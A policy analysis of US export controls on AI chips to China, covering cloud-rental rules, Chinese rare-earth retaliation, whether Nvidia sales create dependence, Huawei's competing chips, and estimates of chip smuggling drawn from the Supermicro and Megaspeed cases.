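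Chinese companies may be less exposed to this than to a loss of training compute. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Chinese officials have told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference and are considering whether to allow Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their newest models. If labs keep using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, the United States can delay their next models but can do much less to the services they already run in China. Services for customers abroad are more vulnerable. Alibaba has warned that the November rule could affect its plans for data centers around the world.

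### Using the lever once

Tan also reports the argument that the United States should hold back because it "can pull this lever only once". If it cuts China off early for a small gain, it may have nothing left to withhold in a crisis.

This is too strong if taken literally. The government can restrict one company and leave the others alone, as Heim and Egan recommended, and it can offer to restore access in return for a concession. Supporters of giving BIS clear legal power over rentals argue that having the power would help in negotiations, even if BIS never used it. China has imposed, suspended and threatened to revive its restrictions on minerals, and they have remained at least partly effective.

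Each cut-off seems likely to weaken the next one. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips in the long run, and he thinks the domestic industry is advancing very fast. It is hard to tell how much of that shift the November rule has caused, because Beijing was already pushing for it. Perry World House reports that Beijing had told data centers in China to get more than half of their semiconductors from Chinese producers. Tan thinks the bargaining power from American chip licenses was declining before the rule. If China will need American compute less each year, the United States also loses leverage by waiting to use it.

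BIS didn't present the November rule as pressure for a particular concession, so the rule doesn't test how much China would concede to keep its access.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

A cut-off may also provoke retaliation, and China can retaliate effectively through its control over minerals. The best known are the rare earths, 17 metals with many industrial uses. Some go into powerful magnets, and China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan.

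China first restricted other materials. In December 2024, it responded to the Biden administration's widening chip controls by banning exports to the United States of several minerals, including gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China accounts for 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

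The first rare-earth controls followed in April 2025, when China began requiring licenses to export seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Later that year the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. In October China announced its broadest restrictions yet. Tan attributes them to the subsidiary rule and, in part, to high American tariffs.

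Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the October measures covered five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, and some materials for lithium batteries and graphite products. China also claimed control for the first time over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with semiconductors.

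After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the United States suspended its new subsidiary rule and China paused its October restrictions for a year. China also suspended its December 2024 ban, but kept the licensing requirement for the first seven rare earths. The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down, while Tan says the administration used its power over export licenses to secure continued access to rare earths. Both accounts fit the facts, since each side suspended a recent restriction. But an American official considering a cut-off should note that China's retaliation got the United States to suspend an export control within weeks.

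China has so far responded to the restriction on rentals only with threats. On November 9, 2026, a week before the United States announced the restriction, China extended the pause on its October measures to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After the announcement, China's foreign ministry called the American rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

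A week later, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

According to the Straits Times, Beijing held back because it was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule, Xi was due to meet Trump again in December, and he wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Beijing retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the United States went further. A few weeks of restraint under these conditions is weak evidence of how China would respond to strict enforcement.

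However, the risk of retaliation isn't a reason to prefer selling. China imposed its December 2024 ban in response to chip controls, so ending exports can provoke retaliation as much as ending rentals can.

### Selling, renting or neither

Opinions on what to supply to China are more varied than a choice between selling and renting. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) favors sales, arguing that withholding American chips speeds up the development of Chinese ones. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that selling chips is unlikely to create lasting dependence. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing sales rules that aim to keep America's total compute ahead instead of keeping each chip sold a generation behind. In *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI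 Chip Sales to China* (2025), Phillips-Robins thought the United States could still keep its edge after Trump approved H200 sales.

Others have wanted to keep the controls on chips but leave rentals open. Egan and Heim took this position in 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, also advised BIS against controlling American companies' rentals to Chinese customers. CSET was more worried about data centers that Chinese cloud companies own abroad, and its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued that the October 2023 controls had already dealt with them.

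Representative Lawler is the most prominent opponent of both sale and rental. He has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, and Tan reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party takes a similar view. They mainly argue that a government that considers a chip too dangerous to sell to China has little reason to let China use it over a network. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS clear authority over rented compute, which BIS could use to ban rentals or license some of them. Tan expects that the United States will eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it keeps limiting China's access to advanced AI.

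One argument for blocking cloud rentals can also support RAND's proposal. Tan explains that blocking rentals would make licensed chip sales a better bargaining tool, because Chinese buyers would have fewer alternatives. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell chips makes rentals a better bargaining tool. It makes sense for a government that mainly wants leverage to allow one and block the other, since allowing both gives buyers an alternative and blocking both leaves no supply it can threaten to cut off. Renting is the better one to allow if American companies own the data centers.

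US policy in late 2026 came closer to allowing neither sales nor rentals. The remote access rule restricted large rentals, and Chan reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although the administration had approved some sales. Few Chinese AI companies could have bought it anyway because, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the Chinese authorities had not let them purchase the chips that Washington approved. Yet Beijing protested when its companies lost access to American chips abroad. One likely reason is that imported chips take far more sales from Chinese chipmakers in their home market than chips rented in Malaysia do.

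## Does selling chips create dependence?

Nvidia and the Trump administration defend chip sales to China largely as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for those developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that America had to win the support of every developer, including those in China. If this works, the United States gains leverage even though it can't recall the chips, because buyers will need more later and won't want anyone else's.

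White House officials have made the same argument about the rest of the world. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the adviser Sriram Krishnan: "Winning the AI race = market share." His colleague David Sacks warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, compared AI with 5G mobile networks, for which many countries bought Huawei's equipment because the United States offered no comparable package.

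### How buyers could become locked in

The argument that selling chips creates dependence starts with software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a system the company has developed since the mid-2000s and officially supports only on its own hardware. CUDA includes libraries of routines tuned for the calculations that AI models use most. Many developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these routines for them. The same PyTorch program can in principle run on Huawei's Ascend chips, using Huawei's own libraries, but some routines may be missing or slow. Leading labs also write their own routines to get more speed out of Nvidia's chips, and they would have to rewrite those to switch to Ascend.

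Engineers build careers on Nvidia's software and learn its tools and faults. Researchers also usually publish new code for Nvidia chips first. A lab that switches to other chips has to retrain its staff and solve problems that Nvidia's users solved years ago.

Networking ties the buyer further to Nvidia. The thousands of chips used to train a model must constantly exchange results, and Nvidia sells the links, switches and software that coordinate them. A lab can't add Huawei chips to an Nvidia cluster and expect the whole cluster to run at full speed. It would more likely build a second cluster for the Huawei chips and divide its work between the two.

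A lab that already uses Nvidia chips can run its old programs on Nvidia's next generation with few changes, so it orders from Nvidia again when it needs more computing power. Huawei then has fewer customers to report faults and less revenue to pay for fixing them. Over time, sales of American chips would therefore keep the Chinese substitute worse than it would otherwise be, and a buyer would lose more from a cut-off.

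The cost of rewriting software is a bigger obstacle to switching chips for small buyers than for large ones. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on chips, rewriting its software would cost $30 million once, and the new chips would do 10 percent less work for the money. Over three years, switching would cost it $60 million, or 20 percent of its chip budget. A company that spends $10 billion a year would also lose 10 percent in performance, but the $30 million rewrite would add only 0.1 percent of its three-year chip budget, or 1 percent if its software cost ten times as much to rewrite. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the cost of rewriting software does little to keep the largest Chinese companies, which matter most to Washington, from switching. The quality and supply of Chinese chips should matter more to those companies.

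The rewriting is also mostly a one-time cost, so it no longer holds a buyer that has already paid it.

### The case that chips mainly add capacity

Critics answer that American chips give a buyer computing power without tying it to any other American technology. AI Frontiers rejects the comparison with 5G, because a country that buys Huawei's network equipment must also use its software, while an AI chip can run any developer's model. Chinese developers created 103 models in 2024 and trained 100 of them on American hardware, so they clearly relied on American chips, but they used them to build competitors to American models. By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many of the companies running Chinese models on American chips were Western.

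A finished model isn't tied to the chip that trained it either, because another chip can run it once someone has written the necessary software. For a popular public model, one company can do that work and share it with everyone. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) says Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model.

Training is harder to move off Nvidia chips than inference, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a fault in a few can interrupt the whole run. In late 2025, Chinese chips were still less reliable than Nvidia's. AI Frontiers blamed this mainly on their less mature software, which made training much slower and more expensive. CUDA therefore probably gives Nvidia substantial leverage over training and less over inference.

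The two sides also disagree about whether an extra American chip replaces a Chinese one. If Huawei has unsold chips, an Nvidia sale takes a customer from it. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, the Nvidia chip adds to China's total and takes little business from Huawei, at least for now. The dependence argument relies on sales holding back the Chinese industry, so it is weakest when China is short of chips.

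### The H20 and the orders that did not return

The H20 is an early test of whether selling chips creates dependence. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the export limits and sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before a new license requirement stopped shipments. Locked-in customers should have come back quickly after the Trump administration let sales resume that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

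Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, around 1 percent of what it had sold two quarters earlier. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, large orders never materialized because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Both explanations weaken the argument that selling chips creates dependence. If Beijing discouraged the purchases, lock-in among developers didn't give Washington much influence over their government. If Chinese chips had become good enough, there was less lock-in than supporters assumed.

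The test isn't decisive, because the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip. Customers might have refused it and still wanted a better one from Nvidia. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip.

### Licensed in Washington, held up in Beijing

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip can get case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's top Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce supply for American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own users. The rule also caps the volume sold to China at half of what the exporter sells in the United States. AI Frontiers calculated that this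 could still allow up to 2 million H200s, about as many as Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials planned to let in far fewer. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

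Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Several other large internet companies received similar numbers over the following months.

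On November 17, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data center products that quarter. When Nvidia issued its forecast for the quarter in August, it had assumed no revenue from China for data center computing.

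Given these figures, Washington can believably threaten to cut off Nvidia's chip sales to China, because Nvidia would lose almost no money. But the threat gives Washington little leverage, because China was buying so few chips that losing them would change little.

AsiaOne, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion in sales would account for only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold some chips to intermediaries elsewhere or not yet counted some of the sales, but the stockpile may also be smaller than reported. Either way, Beijing was withholding approval for large imports while Chinese companies were asking for more chips.

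### What Chinese companies would buy if they could

The companies' behavior fits the dependence argument much better than their government's does. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would have little reason to pay these prices if an equally good Chinese chip were readily available.

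Chinese companies also ordered a weaker Nvidia product. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The list price works out at nearly $12,000 a card. Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of these orders. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the orders at $70 billion and the share that Nvidia could deliver at about 1 percent.

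These orders don't prove that CUDA locks buyers in, because a company short of computing power will buy whatever it can get. Buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order also have a reason to ask for too much. To isolate the effect of the software, we would need to see buyers paying extra for Nvidia when a Chinese chip of equal speed was in stock, and China hasn't had enough good chips for that comparison.

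### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In April 2026, AI Frontiers found that Nvidia's H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. Under the plans Huawei had published by the end of 2025, it would not have a chip that could match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

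Huawei has since announced an earlier date. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT, for training models and generating answers, is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950 and twice that of the H200. Bandwidth is only one part of performance, and customers haven't yet tried the chip at scale. Still, Nvidia would face a stronger substitute if Huawei could make the chip in large numbers.

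Estimates of Huawei's chip production differ widely. The Trump administration thought the company could produce 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Even the higher figure fell far short of Chinese demand.

Memory is a major constraint on Chinese AI chip production. Powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. US rules bar the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM to China, and industry analysts predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it found new imports. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

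*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. These accounts come from unnamed customers and dealers. If they are right, a Chinese lab that switches from Nvidia to Huawei still depends on foreign components that the United States can restrict.

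The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an important limit on Chinese self-reliance, but it doesn't help the case for selling finished chips. If HBM holds back Huawei's output, the company can probably sell every good chip it makes, so Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's computing power rather than displace Huawei's sales. In that case, Beijing's limits on imports make most sense as a way to protect Huawei's future customer base, because developers who get used to Ascend during the shortage may stay with it when supply improves.

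Huawei's share of the Chinese market already looks strong. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, based on the company's own data (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, October 2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate the market for AI servers. Other analysts expected Chinese chips to take 90% of it (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). These shares are weak evidence of which chips developers prefer, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict what they can buy.

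### Did the controls cause self-reliance?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and released its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. Beijing would almost certainly have supported Chinese AI chips even without the later controls.

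But for years this policy had little effect on which chips AI developers used. In 2024, a decade after the investment fund began, Chinese developers still trained nearly all their models on American hardware. Companies had little reason to use worse chips while they could buy good ones or still hope to. The controls gave them a reason to switch and gave Beijing a stronger case for telling companies what to buy.

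Lifting the controls would not necessarily undo the change. Washington allowed sales of the H20 again and then of the much better H200, and Beijing responded by limiting purchases. Beijing might have done so anyway, or it may have concluded from the sudden H20 ban in April 2025 that any supply from the United States was temporary. Both explanations fit the record, and under either one, another round of sales is unlikely to restore the old dependence. Supporters of sales have a better argument about earlier policy, since Chinese companies might not have moved at all if they had kept their access after October 2022.

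### Limiting total computing power

In an April 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the Trump administration wants to export chips and ask how it could do so without losing the American lead. They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. They would let this ratio fall slightly, to perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, and use the lower ratio to decide how many chips to sell.

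They would also allow no chip better than the best Chinese chip available in large numbers. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers, but faster progress in American chip design wouldn't automatically reach China. The H200 was too good to pass this test when they proposed it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has a stricter plan that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

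The January rule's volume cap, by contrast, compares one set of new sales with another and does not count what China already has or makes for itself. Suppose the United States has 200 units of computing power. The table shows how many units it could export under different ratios, depending on how many China has without those exports.

| China's computing power before the new exports | Exports allowed at 8 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
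|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 18 | 7 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 0 |

Each unit added to the estimate of China's own computing power takes one unit off the permitted exports, so the disagreement over Huawei's output could change the limit substantially. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 600,000 chips. If all of these were 910Cs, they would equal about 450,000 H200s in processing power, more than twice as many as Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. Officials would also have to estimate how many chips are smuggled and how long older ones last. Moolenaar would have intelligence agencies produce one estimate a year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that an error could then affect a whole year of orders, and the chips would remain in use for several years after that.

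A cap on the total is a sensible way to preserve a lead, since a large number of slightly older chips can also train a strong model, but it is less suited to creating dependence. China would be allowed fewer American chips as it made more of its own, and under the quality limit its developers could buy Chinese chips about as fast as any Nvidia could sell them. Their only reasons to keep buying from Nvidia would then be its software, reliability and price. The cap also wouldn't let Washington reward or punish China's conduct unless officials could still refuse sales that the ratio allowed.

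### How much China still depends on American chips

Chinese AI companies still depend on Nvidia for training, and they pay very high prices when they can't buy through normal channels. Beijing seems to accept some of this dependence, since it let companies import limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Companies can also use Nvidia chips outside the mainland, including rented ones.

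There is no evidence that this need gives Washington much influence over the Chinese government. The approval of H200 sales followed trade negotiations, so the United States may have received something in return. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out, even though Chinese companies wanted them, which made future sales much harder to use as a bargaining tool. Washington would first have to persuade Beijing to let Chinese companies rely on American chips again, and every sudden ban makes that harder.

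Huawei's 960DT could show how much of Chinese labs' remaining dependence on Nvidia comes from CUDA. If Huawei can deliver the chip in volume and the labs still prefer Nvidia for training at a similar speed and price, CUDA is keeping them there. If they switch within a few months, they depended on Nvidia mostly because its chips were better and Chinese ones were scarce.

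## Chip smuggling and what enforcement has caught

Chinese companies also get American chips that the US government never approved for sale to them. Smugglers order the chips through companies in other countries and ship them on to China. This is the main way exported chips leak, and it weakens any threat to stop selling them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in during 2026. The smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

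The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. At the low end, smuggling would be a secondary source, and most illegal shipments would already have led to an indictment or investigation.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips totalled the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips, which rose by only two thirds, because many of the later ones were Nvidia's much faster Blackwells. US policy probably contributed too, since Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips reached them illegally within about three months.

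### Two ways to count smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade somewhere and then find a user in China. Epoch AI made one estimate from each end.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

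For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find these dealers because selling the chips is legal there. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds about a fifth for chips that companies smuggle in without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

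The combined figure averages the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. It is 660,000, which is closer to the resale estimate, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is only justified if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods partly rely on the same cases, and both depend on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

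### The detection rate

The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent. Its low end is 10 percent, and its high end is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote. It based this partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

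By a rough calculation, about 150,000 H100e of the known chips reached China. This estimate uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases and applies its general discount for inaccurate reports.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

By comparison, if Megaspeed, the second-largest case, diverted nothing, the total at a 25 percent detection rate would fall only to about 440,000.

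The 25 percent figure may be too low. The two largest cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged volume, and a scheme worth billions of dollars leaves more traces than a student carrying six chips in a suitcase. Detected cases could therefore account for a larger share of smuggled chips than of smugglers. However, prosecutors announced the largest case almost a year after some of its shipments, so more of the 2025 trade may still surface.

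Trade statistics can show signs of smuggling that enforcement has missed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Exporters breaking US law have much more reason to hide shipments than Chinese importers do. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is weak evidence on its own. But if most of it is smuggling, Malaysia alone would account for more than half of the 290,000 H100e at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, making a total that low less plausible.

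### Two other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable, and their interval ran from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

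ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025. The table gives all the figures in H100e, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

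ChinaTalk slightly overstates its total by counting each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, although about a third were probably older A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, the total would be about 415,000.

The three estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS one, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024. They are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median of 240,000 by 30 percent to account for the Supermicro indictment.

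By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of the compute inside China, nearly as much as Chinese companies had bought legally from foreign suppliers. Even with this much smuggling, export controls make computing more expensive in China. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and they are worth less to their owners because Nvidia won't service them.

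### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a former sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Supermicro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme and that it is working with investigators.

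According to the indictment, the defendants sent the servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room to store or use so many, and brokers then shipped most of them to China. To fool auditors, the defendants allegedly doctored their paperwork and displayed dummy servers, using a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

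The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total arrived there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth reached China.

The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and is due for sentencing in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. As of October, the former sales manager had not appeared in court. The guilty plea is strong evidence that some diversion took place, but no trial has tested the amounts or the case against the other two.

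On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege he used his companies to hide that some server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Justice Department says one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

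The new charges also mean that Epoch AI's smuggling estimates may count some chips twice. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, partly because press reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed. If the two cases overlap, the total of 282,000 H100e in its list of allegations is too high by up to 111,000.

### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. It also reported that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips when it counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Because these figures don't show where the missing chips went, Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

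The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

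In Singapore's own investigation, police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they were still investigating the company and six other people in November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

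On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and BIS will review any application to supply them under a presumption of denial. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue every legal avenue to protect its rights.

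The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't say any diversion took place. The December indictment goes further and alleges that three individuals diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, though Megaspeed itself is not a defendant.

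BIS can list a company without proving anything in court, yet in this case the listing came about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after the inspection. It applies only to new supplies, so it doesn't recover any chips that have already left Megaspeed's data centers.

### Why sold chips are hard to police

An exporter normally knows its direct customer. A smuggler can set up a company to act as that customer, give it a plausible address outside China, and replace it when someone becomes suspicious. The exporter may have checked the buyer in good faith and still not know who will end up with the chips.

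Inspections can catch this, but BIS has only a few officers abroad, and they need the host government's cooperation. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers with eight chips each. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need seven working weeks, and a minute is too short to tell a real server from a dummy with a genuine serial number.

Manufacturers can also inspect installations, though this doesn't always prevent smuggling. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Even a thorough inspection only confirms where the chips are that day, and the owner can move them afterward.

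A cloud provider, by contrast, doesn't have to wonder whether its chips are still there.

### Prosecutions and penalties

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Justice Department. In the same statement, the department reported an eighteen-fold increase in the Commerce Department's monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all export cases, and the departments didn't give the amounts behind it, so it is hard to tell how much more a chip smuggler now risks.

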